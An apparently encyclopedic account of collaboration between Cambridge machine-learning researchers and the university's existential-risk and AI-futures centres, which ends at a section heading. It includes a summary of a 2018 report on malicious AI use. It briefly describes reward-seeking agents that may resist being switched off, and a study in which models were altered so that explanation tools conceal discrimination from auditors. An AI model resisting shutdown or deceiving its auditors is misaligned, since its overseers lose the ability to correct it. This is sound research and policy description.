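# Collaboration between Cambridge machine learning researchers and the university's centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence

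## The Cambridge departments and centres involved

At the University of Cambridge, researchers in the Department of Engineering and the Department of Computer Science and Technology build machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Two research centres at the university study how such systems may affect human societies and how people might keep them under control. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on risks that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, including artificial intelligence (AI). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (the Leverhulme Centre) works on the nature, ethics and impact of AI.

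Cambridge's technical research on AI and its research on AI governance may have gone on separately, since colleagues can work at the same university for a decade without sharing a paper, a student or a budget. From outside, the researchers can look like a single AI safety community trying to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The University encouraged that view in *Research Horizons Issue 35*, an issue of its research magazine, which presented the engineers who build learning systems and the two centres as parts of one effort to make AI benefit humanity.

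### The technical departments

The Machine Learning Group is part of the Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory, in the Department of Engineering's Information Engineering division. Some members of the laboratory study the brain, using mathematical models of nervous systems and experiments on human learning, while others build artificial learning systems. The University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* explains this combination by saying that biological systems adapt far better than machines do, so engineers can learn from them.

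The Cambridge Machine Learning Group specialises in Bayesian inference, according to its *About Us* page. A Bayesian model expresses conclusions as probabilities and updates them as data come in, so its results include a measure of uncertainty. Members apply these methods in neuroscience, bioinformatics, finance, social networks and physics, and look for collaborators throughout the university.

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group sorts its research under 22 topics, from Gaussian processes to machine hearing. The list includes fairness and interpretability (the study of how a trained system arrives at its outputs) but not safety or alignment. This is weak evidence that the group does little safety research, since a paper on safety could easily be listed under reinforcement learning or interpretability. Some of the engineers' plans also came close to safety without using the word. *Machine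 Learning for Tomorrow*, an Engineering Department project funded by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, aimed to make machine learning "efficient, flexible, robust and automated". Robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change, matters as much to companies selling products as it does to safety researchers.

The Department of Computer Science and Technology, also known as the Computer Lab, covers a wider range of methods. The University of Cambridge's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists deep learning, causal modelling, logical reasoning and natural language processing among them, with applications from personalised medicine to automated theorem proving. The department's AI group also works on genomics and computer vision, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence Group*.

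Machine learning at Cambridge is therefore spread across departments. *Machine Learning at Cambridge Computer Lab*, a set of slides on opportunities for students, lists three research groups in computer science and at least two in engineering. A tie between one of the centres and one professor's group may not have extended to the other groups. Here, "Cambridge engineers" means the staff and students who do machine learning research in either department, though many of them would call themselves computer scientists or statisticians.

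### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER grew out of a taxi ride that Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in 2011. Price was a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and Tallinn was one of the founders of Skype. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was less pessimistic, but he was impressed that someone from the software business took the danger so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former President of the Royal Society who had written about catastrophic risk for years, and the three agreed to found a centre.

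They put up a website in June 2012, and in November the University of Cambridge publicised the proposal for a centre on "extinction-level" risks from technology. Price used the term "existential risk" more narrowly than most people now do. He meant catastrophic risks to the species from human technologies, and he left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had already studied them comparatively well. AI had brought Price and Tallinn together, but it was never the centre's only subject. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) credits Rees with widening the agenda early on to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. When CSER began a monthly seminar in 2015, the first debate was about laboratory work on dangerous flu viruses.

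In its first years the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was mostly a list of eminent names. The founders announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post. A donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and grant writing. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER, giving it its first institutional home. An early application to the European Research Council named four investigators, none of them a machine learning researcher: Price, Rees, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

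In April 2015 Hebden still described CSER as a network of people with no physical site, though it had money for three postdoctoral researchers to start by that summer. A larger grant followed, of about $2.7 million, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018. One of the eight outputs the foundation displays is plainly about AI. Others deal with biological engineering, patents, historical narrative and the philosophical puzzle of whether people can predict a choice they are still making. The foundation may display only some of the outputs, but their range fits the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, which describes the centre as highly interdisciplinary and drawing heavily on ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of science. CSER's best-developed method was structured expert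 elicitation, in which researchers question specialists about matters with too little data for a forecast, using a procedure that controls for the specialists' biases.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The second centre began as a proposal that CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to develop. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant for it from the Leverhulme Trust, a charitable funder. The centre would be independent of CSER and have partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

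In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained how the Leverhulme Centre would differ from CSER. CSER studied catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Leverhulme Centre would keep long-term AI safety at its core but also cover nearer problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons. The ten-year grant would pay for about ten postdoctoral posts, spread across disciplines and shared between Cambridge and its partner universities.

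The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking. The School of Arts and Humanities hosted it (University of Cambridge, 2016). The first phase consisted of seven projects over three years, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* names four of them: science and value, policy and responsible innovation, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. The range of disciplines was wide from the start and seems to have grown wider. The centre's later description, *About the project*, lists machine learning and engineering together with philosophy, history, literary studies, media studies and design. By then the list of partner sites no longer included Oxford.

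### Engineers in the founding plans

CSER's founders made no specific commitment to work with Cambridge engineers. Price hoped in 2012 to attract "world class minds from a variety of disciplines", and the advisers who had signed up included people from computing, science, policy, law and risk. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the goal as steering a small fraction of the university's intellectual resources towards the safe use of technology. An engineer could read that as an invitation, but it came without a named department, a joint post or a programme.

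Later statements of purpose do mention "technologists". The Templeton grant was meant to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood extreme risks, and CRASSH's *About CSER* lists almost the same three groups, with the word "global" in front. "Technologist" is a broad term, and CSER probably used it to mean people in companies at least as much as those in the Engineering Department. One of the plans Hebden reported in 2015 was to bring in researchers and leaders from industry for visits of a few weeks.

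The Leverhulme Centre's plans went further, making work with machine learning researchers a stated aim from the beginning. The 2015 announcement listed computer scientists first among the people the centre would bring together, and its planned research covered technical questions as well as practical and philosophical ones. Zoubin Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering, became deputy director under Price. His colleagues in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group published the news in *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016).

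It is harder to tell how far the aim extended to the rest of his department. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) names CSER itself and the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, as the bodies with which the new centre would collaborate "extensively". At the launch a year later, the emphasis was on industry and policymakers. CSER and the new centre later created a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, to study the long-term effects of AI and ways of shaping them. Its stated partners are those two centres and do not include a technical department.

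### Technical work, governance work and alignment

It helps to classify research by its result rather than by the researcher's affiliation. Technical work produces a method, an experiment, a theorem or a measurement concerning AI systems. The University of Cambridge's *Machine learning* describes a typical case from engineering. A neural network that can distinguish one year's car models has to learn new models the next year, and it tends to lose the ability to recognise the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Turner, a Cambridge engineer, and his colleagues were trying to build networks that learn new information incrementally and retain the old.

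Governance work is research on the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. One example is the project on how to regulate autonomous weapons, listed in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*. Military demand gives states a strong reason to develop advanced AI, and lawyers, ethicists and AI researchers had already raised concerns, some of them in informal expert talks at the United Nations. The project would produce an argument about law and policy, which did not require training a neural network.

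Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If a system learns by collecting rewards for a task, switching it off stops the rewards, so the learning process may favour behaviour that prevents the switching off, even though no designer asked for that. One line of research in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value alignment problem* project tried to modify such agents so that they would not resist interruption. Technical work with a safety purpose is the most obvious place for engineers and a centre worried about AI risk to collaborate, but the project was led by teams at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell ran the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre's founders had, in effect, placed its central alignment project with partners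 elsewhere, although Cambridge had a large machine learning group of its own.

The Leverhulme Centre's work went beyond governance. Its trust and transparency project, outlined in the University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency*, dealt with how AI systems make decisions, when people can rely on them and when they may fail. The plan included technical work to make neural networks easier to interpret, which overlapped with a topic on the Machine Learning Group's list.

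### Three tests of a single community

A friendly remark in a press release costs nothing, and nor does an invitation to a seminar. Three tests ask for more.

1. **Shared people.** The same people hold roles on both sides. The clearest case is a shared appointment, in which one person has a post or formal role in a technical department and in one of the centres. An affiliation counts for less: a centre may list someone as an affiliate without paying or supervising them, and the title by itself does not show how much time they spend there. Ghahramani's appointment met this test before the Leverhulme Centre had opened its doors.

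2. **Regular joint work.** The two sides keep producing research or policy reports together. A joint paper has at least one author who is a Cambridge engineer and at least one from CSER or the Leverhulme Centre, going by the affiliations printed on it. That rule is crude. It misses advice that never led to authorship, and it counts a report with dozens of signatories in the same way as a paper that two people wrote over a year. A run of joint papers, with some of the same authors returning, is much better evidence than a single one.

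3. **A link that outlasts individuals.** Shared money, supervision or management would keep the connection alive if one person left. Professors move, and in machine learning they often move to companies. If a student has one supervisor in engineering and another in a centre, or if both sides depend on the same grant, then somebody has a duty to carry on. A deputy directorship passes this test only if another engineer takes it over when the first one goes.

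## Shared posts, student affiliations and university structures

Ghahramani, deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence since it began, gave up the post in March 2021, according to the centre's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. During or after his term, four other people in Cambridge machine learning had ties to one of the two centres: the researcher Adrian Weller, the assistant professor David Krueger, and two doctoral students, Umang Bhatt and Katherine Collins. Some of these ties were jobs or came with money, while others were only affiliations.

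### Ghahramani's deputy directorship

While he was deputy director, Ghahramani also led the Machine Learning Group in the Engineering Department, according to C2D3's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, an entry in a Cambridge data science directory. He was therefore well placed to bring engineers into the centre. He was also trying to build an "automatic statistician", software that would analyse data and explain in ordinary language how certain its predictions were. The centre's trust and transparency project worked on the same problem of making systems explain their answers.

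How much time he gave the centre is less clear. He was Cambridge's liaison director at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. For part of the period he was also chief scientist and vice-president for AI at Uber, according to ELLIS Unit Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. These biographies give his title at the centre but don't describe its duties or mention any pay, and his engineering chair presumably provided his university salary.

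Ghahramani had moved from Uber to Google's AI research division by the time the centre updated his biography. He is now a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and still Professor of Information Engineering, according to ai@cam's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. He therefore remains in the Engineering Department, at least in name, but no longer has a role at the Leverhulme Centre.

There is no sign that another engineer took over the deputy directorship. Stephen Cave, the centre's academic director, is a philosopher. Rachel Adams, its new executive director, founded and runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Dorian Peters, an associate director in 2023, had spent much of her career as a designer. The engineers she worked with were at Imperial College London, not Cambridge. She spent two days a week helping them use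 the centre's ideas in their own practice, as she explained in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023).

### Weller's two posts

Weller has held posts in machine learning and at the Leverhulme Centre since at least 2018. The host of his lecture *Trust Transparency and AI* (2018), at St George's House in Windsor, introduced him as a senior research fellow in machine learning at the university and at the Leverhulme Centre, where he led the trust and transparency project. He had a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University and had held senior jobs in finance.

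Adrian Weller's title at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has changed over the years. The World Economic Forum's *Adrian Weller* describes him as an executive fellow, and the centre's *Adrian Weller* as programme director for Trust and Society. The programme widened the range of work he managed. The University of Cambridge describes it as a cluster of projects on how AI affects society today, including the original project on trust and another on politics and democracy. The centre also lists under his name a project on what religious communities think about AI, and he had already led a consultation on that subject at St George's House. As a machine learning researcher, he was directing work that political scientists or theologians would normally do.

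Weller's post is the clearest shared appointment between the technical departments and either centre, because it included responsibility for other people's research. It was a weaker link to work on catastrophic risk, because the Trust and Society programme covered the fairness, reliability and accountability of systems already in use. Some of that work could help with more dangerous systems, since people can control a machine more easily if they can inspect its reasoning, but the programme's published descriptions do not mention that purpose.

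Weller also holds a Turing AI Fellowship for trustworthy machine learning and heads work on safe and ethical AI at the Turing Institute, according to *Adrian Weller*, his biography at the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. With this outside support, he could probably have continued his technical research without the Leverhulme Centre. None of these biographies shows how the university, the institute and the centre divided the cost of his time.

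The same biography describes Weller as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The list of people that CSER published in January 2025 does not include him on the advisory board or among the staff or research affiliates. The advice may have been informal, or it may have ended. Weller's policy reports with researchers from the centres are better evidence of contact with CSER than this title.

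### Doctoral students and what the money bought

Bhatt's doctorate is the best example of a centre paying for technical work in the Engineering Department. Weller supervised him in the Machine Learning Group, and the Leverhulme Centre's Trust and Transparency Initiative funded him with donations from Google, according to the group. Bhatt credits Google DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust. The scholarship ran from 2019 to 2023, according to *Umang Bhatt*, a profile from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. He also held fellowships or studentships from the Partnership on AI, Mozilla and the Turing Institute during those years, but the centre funded him the longest.

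The Machine Learning Group lists nine of Bhatt's papers, and Weller is a named author of at least eight. Most are technical. One introduced CLUE, a method for explaining why a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty is uncertain about an input. CLUE alters the input, while keeping it realistic, so that the network becomes more confident. Comparing the two versions shows a person which features caused the uncertainty. Bhatt and his colleagues tested the method against alternatives and in a study with human users.

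Another of the papers, *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), bears more directly on regulation. Companies and regulators often use software that ranks the features behind a model's decision, partly to check whether the model discriminates. Bhatt, Weller, Botty Dimanov and the Cambridge AI researcher Mateja Jamnik modified a trained model so that several popular tools of this kind gave misleading rankings. The model's accuracy barely changed, and it could still use a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex, while the rankings made that feature look unimportant. A regulator who relied on the rankings could therefore clear a discriminatory model.

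*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) came closer to governance work. Bhatt and colleagues from several organisations examined how companies and other bodies use explanation methods in practice. In most cases, the engineers who had built the model used the explanations to debug it. The people affected by the model's decisions seldom saw them, although the methods were usually justified as a way to be open with those people. The centre's money thus paid for an engineering student to produce both a technical tool and evidence that such tools were not serving the public. This connected technical and governance work, but only through a single studentship under a single supervisor.

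Collins had a looser tie. She was a student fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence while taking a master's degree in machine learning, and she planned to start a doctorate with Weller in October 2022, according to the centre's *Katie Collins*. The centre lists no stipend with the fellowship. She had come to Britain as a Marshall Scholar, so the scholarship probably covered at least her first years. Collins names Weller as her supervisor and Richard Turner, also an engineer, as her adviser. Her doctorate had no second supervisor from philosophy or policy.

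Some of Collins's work shows the students forming a small group of their own. Bhatt mentored her during her master's degree, and in 2022 they and Weller published a study of how people label images for training AI systems. Such labels usually assign each image to a single category with complete certainty. The researchers instead asked 248 people to express their uncertainty, and found that models trained on the answers performed about as well as earlier ones while needing far fewer labellers. Each label took longer to collect, which partly offset the benefit of needing fewer people.

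Supervision across the two sides depended on Weller, who was both Bhatt's supervisor in engineering and a programme leader at the Leverhulme Centre, so no one else from the centre had to be involved. The centre had doctoral students who were supervised across departments, but engineering was not always one of those departments. The Cambridge Department of Psychology lists one student who worked jointly with the Department of History and Philosophy of Science and was based at the centre. That student gave the same psychological tests to children and to deep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, and compared the results. A computer scientist could easily have co-supervised the project.

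Some of the same people also taught together in the Engineering Department. Bhatt was a teaching assistant for Ghahramani's course on probabilistic machine learning in autumn 2020, and later spent two years as an assistant on an inference course that Krueger taught first with Turner and then with José Miguel Hernández-Lobato. Both were standard engineering courses, while the Leverhulme Centre developed its own degrees in AI ethics. The first, a part-time master's, was entering its fourth year by 2023, and its students included technology executives, lawyers, artists and health service staff.

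### Krueger and the affiliation with CSER

Krueger was the Cambridge engineer whose interests came closest to CSER's. He aims to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*, and he pursues this through technical research, governance and public advocacy.

Funders who shared that concern supported his own research. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $250,000 over four years for his machine learning work at Cambridge. The ARM Fund's *David Krueger* describes another award, of $200,000 in February 2021, for computing equipment to start a group on deep learning and alignment. The group had fewer than two graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) per member, and none was state of the art. One reason for the award was that a professor with a laboratory could train a steady supply of new safety researchers.

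CSER's formal role was slight. In January 2025 the centre listed Krueger and the evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo among more than two dozen research affiliates, separately from its full-time staff. Neither grant was for a joint post or programme with CSER. An affiliate may still talk to the staff every week, so Krueger's papers are a better guide than his affiliation to how much he worked with the centre.

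Krueger then left for the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. His teaching at Cambridge ended with the job, but Mila's biography still lists CSER as one of his affiliations. Since he could keep that affiliation from another continent, it never depended on the Engineering Department and is poor evidence of a local link.

Krueger had also contributed to ai@cam, a university-wide initiative that supports the development of AI for science and society. The ai@cam page *David Krueger* lists a blog post on how safety research could reduce the risks of AI and an item on progress in generative AI. These contributions brought safety research into the university's wider discussion of AI, though a blog post does not create a lasting tie between departments.

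### The structures above the centres

AI: Futures and Responsibility, the joint programme of CSER and the Leverhulme Centre, was the structure most closely related to AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh directed it, and by January 2025 CSER listed him among its alumni, with director of the programme as his current title. The programme could connect the two centres, but it gave no Cambridge engineer a say in how either was run.

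Engineers got more authority in a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), where Per Ola Kristensson, Professor of Interactive Systems Engineering, is a co-director. CHIA formally opened in February 2023, according to Churchill College's *Churchill Fellow putting humans at the heart of AI development*. Its founders thought that AI development had been left too much to technical specialists and that researchers from the cognitive, social and environmental sciences should help guide it. In the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI*, Kristensson argued that the centre needed close ties with industry, policymakers and civil society to have any effect.

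The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) also has professors of robotics and artificial intelligence among its associate directors. Turner and Weller are members, and the evaluation researchers Hernández-Orallo and John Burden are fellows. CHIA runs its own master's and doctoral programmes and has appointed academic staff, so the engineers who help lead it have some influence over hiring and training. By these measures, it is closer to Cambridge engineering than CSER or the Leverhulme Centre has ever been.

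CHIA has a different purpose, however, as its researchers mostly try to make AI more useful to its users. One doctoral student was improving software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes, and others worked on medical diagnosis and checking news. The director, Anna Korhonen, wanted language technology to reach at least a thousand more languages. The University of Cambridge also mentioned work on "improving the safety of AI", without describing it.

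According to the student newspaper Varsity, Google, an AI developer, was to be CHIA's first funding partner, providing research funding and support for a postdoctoral fellowship. The newspaper described this as an extension of a long partnership, under which Google DeepMind had already established a professorship of machine learning in the computer science department. Google had also donated to the Leverhulme Centre's work on trust and transparency. This funding did not oblige the recipients to work with one another.

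In November 2023 the university placed all three centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Korhonen said it would "bring those developing AI and those investigating its implications for humanity together". This sounds like an admission that the two groups had been separate. However, the launch announcement contrasted the "technical development" at CHIA with the work of the other two centres and did not mention the Engineering Department's Machine Learning Group.

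The Institute for Technology and Humanity belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, and neither of the technical departments controls it. Cave and Korhonen now run it together, according to its *Academic staff* page. Korhonen's research interests are in computer science, but her chair in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, is in the languages and linguistics faculty.

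It is unclear how much the Institute for Technology and Humanity itself can do to promote collaboration. At its launch, it described itself as an "umbrella structure" in which the centres would continue their own work and start new collaborations "where opportunities arise". It put the centres at a single address and shares some administration with them; in January 2025, for example, CSER's co-ordinator was also the institute's deputy manager. Its degrees range from global risk to human-inspired AI. Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a publicly funded directory, states in its entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* that the institute does not provide funding. This probably means that it makes no grants, rather than that it has no budget. If so, the institute can encourage an engineer and a risk researcher to work together but cannot pay them to do so.

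According to the launch announcement, the institute also had close ties to ai@cam. Engineers take part in that initiative, and Weller and Ghahramani both have profiles on its site. But the announcement did not mention any shared funding or any ai@cam authority over the centres' research.

### Staff and funding in 2025 and 2026

Weller is still the clearest example of someone with a shared appointment. As of July 2026, ai@cam's *Adrian Weller* listed his directorship of research in machine learning alongside the Leverhulme Centre programme. His link has lasted at least eight years, longer than Ghahramani's, but it is unclear whether it would continue if he left. Ghahramani's link did not continue after he left, and the only remaining trace of Krueger's is a line in a biography from Montreal.

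Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia, became director of CSER in 2023, and Sonja Amadae had replaced him by May 2026. Amadae had been a CSER research affiliate, so an affiliation can lead to a larger role, though no Cambridge engineer is known to have taken that route.

It is unclear what has replaced the original Leverhulme grant. The grant covered ten years, ending in October 2026 if the university counted from the centre's opening. The Leverhulme Trust awarded it after a call for "bold, disruptive thinking", as the Future of Life Institute reported, and funders usually expect such projects to find other support in time. The centre has kept appointing people, including Adams, so it must have some other funding. The university invites donations through its page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. No single grant of similar size has come to light, and without one,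 another studentship like Bhatt's is less likely.

The students' links have mostly moved to the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). Collins became a research associate there in the last year of her engineering doctorate, according to CHIA's *Katie Collins*. Bhatt went to New York University and the Turing Institute, then returned to Cambridge as CHIA's assistant professor in trustworthy AI. This is not strictly a shared appointment, because CHIA is neither CSER nor the Leverhulme Centre, and his computer science fellowship is at King's College, not in the department. But he and Weller agreed to jointly supervise a doctoral student, Noah Broestl, who is the first student in these records to have one supervisor in the institute and another with a post in engineering.

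That arrangement may have ended. MBZUAI describes Bhatt's Cambridge post in the past tense and lists him as an affiliated assistant professor in Abu Dhabi. The King's College, Cambridge page *Umang Bhatt* still listed him at the institute in May 2026, as did the institute's staff list. He may hold both positions, or the Cambridge pages may be out of date.

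## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

In February 2018, four CSER researchers and 22 other people published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do deliberate harm. The group included staff from an AI developer, a computer security company, a digital rights group and several universities, but nobody from Cambridge's own machine learning groups.

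### The Oxford workshop and the draft

The report began as a workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) chaired it. According to CSER, their two centres and the Leverhulme Centre organised the workshop and invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

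The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on risks that had received little attention. Participants then split into groups to imagine attacks and then defences. A smaller group returned the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which defensive measures seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the notes and further research, and sent it to all the participants and to other specialists.

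Sixteen of the 36 people on the participant list became authors. The other ten authors, including two of the four from CSER, are not on the list, although Vice reported that all 26 had met in Oxford. *Shahar Avin* (EA Global, 2017), a post from an effective altruism conference series, announced a talk in which Avin presented the workshop's findings before the report came out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on extreme risks, paid for part of the project. In the institute's summary, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counted 14 institutions among the authors' employers. SiliconANGLE's *It's true, says new report* (2018) dated the release to Tuesday 20 February, exactly a year after the workshop closed.

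### Who wrote it

The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with their affiliations. Several have more than one affiliation, but the table below puts each person under a single institution.

| Institution | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Brundage, Garfinkel, Dafoe, Roff, Flynn, Farquhar, Lyle, Evans | 8 |
| CSER, University of Cambridge | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard, Belfield | 4 |
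| OpenAI | Clark, Page, Amodei | 3 |
| Endgame | Filar, Hyrum Anderson | 2 |
| Center for a New American Security | Scharre, Allen | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy | Toner | 1 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Eckersley | 1 |
| American University | Zeitzoff | 1 |
| Stanford University | Steinhardt | 1 |
| Yale University | Crootof | 1 |
| University of Bath | Bryson | 1 |
| University of Louisville | Yampolskiy | 1 |

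All four Cambridge authors listed CSER as their affiliation, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed the Leverhulme Centre. The report was therefore a collaboration between CSER and technical people at other institutions, not with Cambridge machine learning researchers.

Neither Ghahramani nor Weller is on the participant list, although Ghahramani's own Leverhulme Centre was one of the three organisers. The only participant who may have brought technical knowledge from Cambridge is Ross Anderson, whom the list places at the university without a department. He is presumably the computer security researcher whose chapter on internet security appears among the references. If so, his expertise was in security, not machine learning. The report thanks him for his comments but does not list him as an author.

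The Cambridge contribution was still large. Avin was the second author and shared the role of corresponding author with Brundage. The other three Cambridge authors were listed sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth. Haydn Belfield's strength was in policy. According to his biography in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, he had studied philosophy, politics and economics and worked as a researcher for a member of the British shadow cabinet. He was also an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, though the report does not list this affiliation.

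Researchers at OpenAI and Endgame supplied much of the technical knowledge. Dario Amodei of OpenAI had co-written the paper cited in the report on systems that exploit flaws in the goals their designers give them. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of Endgame, a computer security company, had run experiments in which one machine learning system learned to evade another designed to detect malicious software. Those experiments are some of the strongest evidence in the report. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, both known for research on fooling machine learning systems, were among those who read the draft. People from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft Research had attended the workshop.

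CSER thus had little trouble finding engineers through Oxford and companies who would talk about misuse. The workshop covered hacking, drones and propaganda, so research on attacks on software was more relevant than expertise in Bayesian inference. This is probably one reason no one from the Machine Learning Group wrote a chapter, though it hardly explains why no one from the group attended for even a day. Cambridge engineers did not take part until a follow-up report in 2020.

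### From the properties of AI to the attacks

Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed, at least as laboratory demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody meant to harm somebody else. They left out mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers might neglect safety to get ahead. They also distinguished their subject from AI safety, which deals with unintended harm from AI systems. The project was unusually near-term and practical for a centre founded to study threats to the whole species.

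The argument starts with six properties of AI that matter to an attacker. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. For example, a program that searches software for flaws helps whoever runs it. AI is often efficient, doing a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, so adding computing power or running more copies gets more of the same work done. It can outperform people at some tasks. It can put physical and psychological distance between attacker and victim. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish their papers and code, and others often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or craft an input that the system misclassifies but a person would read correctly.

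*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues from these properties that the threats people face will change in three ways if adequate defences are not developed in the meantime.

The first change is that existing threats expand. As tools become cheaper and more widely available, more people can carry out a given attack, those who already could can attack more often, and some targets become worth attacking for the first time. The report's main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, so fraudsters reserve it for valuable victims and send everyone else crude bulk messages. If software can do the research and the writing, ordinary people may start to receive the tailored messages that once went only to executives and officials.

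Distance could also expand threats by making people more willing to attack, though the evidence for this is weaker. The report notes that operators of military drones often develop post-traumatic stress, and infers that an attacker who did not have to watch or pull a trigger would be less disturbed. The drone operators' stress directly shows that killing from far away still disturbs people who see it happen. The inference to fully automated attacks is plausible but untested.

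The second change is that AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but software was becoming able to. AI could also steer every aircraft in a large swarm, which no team of pilots could do. Attackers may also exploit weaknesses in the victim's own AI. Altering a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a driverless car's software misread it. If many vehicles or weapons run the same software, one trick could make them all fail at once, whereas human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at the same time.

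The third change the report predicts is in the typical attack, which would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. Automation weakens this trade-off, which has provided much of society's protection against fraud because a clumsy message sent to a million people is easy to recognise.

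### Three domains and one scenario

The authors applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, looking in each for "points of control" where somebody could intervene.

The report's evidence on digital security consisted of experiments by researchers trying to expose weaknesses. One team had built a system that wrote tailored Twitter posts, and many recipients clicked on the link in them. The report identified no publicly documented attack by a criminal or a government that used AI, but defenders already used it widely to filter spam and detect malicious software. Big companies had an advantage in defence because a single spam filter trained on the mail of millions of users protects all of them, though centralisation also means that a successful break-in can do more damage.

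Physical security looked worse in the short run. Robots were spreading quickly, and American owners had registered more than 670,000 drones by 2017. Defences such as radar, nets and lasers were expensive, so governments could protect airports and military bases but not every crowded street. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted a growing gap between attack and defence. It identified manufacturing as one useful point of control, because DJI held about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market and regulators could set minimum standards for a few large firms more easily than for thousands of programmers.

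The political section is about surveillance and persuasion. Authoritarian governments could already collect information on most of their citizens, but lacked the staff to examine it. AI would reduce the staff needed, for example by picking out likely leaders of a protest movement. In democracies, the greater concerns were automated accounts, personalised propaganda and fabricated video. Fakes would cause harm even when nobody believed them, since a politician caught on a genuine recording could claim it was forged. The report suggests defences for democracies, such as methods of authenticating video, but describes preventing authoritarian governments from making full use of AI as much harder.

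Short fictional scenarios illustrate the three domains, and the best known is about an assassination. An attacker hides a bomb in a commercial cleaning robot of the same make that a ministry uses. The robot recognises a minister by her face and approaches her. Police trace it to a shop where the buyer paid in cash, and have no further leads. The story illustrates several of the six properties. The robot is an ordinary product, its recognition software has harmless uses, and the attacker is far from the building. The report warned that some scenarios might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might never happen even if possible.

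### Recommendations to two groups that seldom talked
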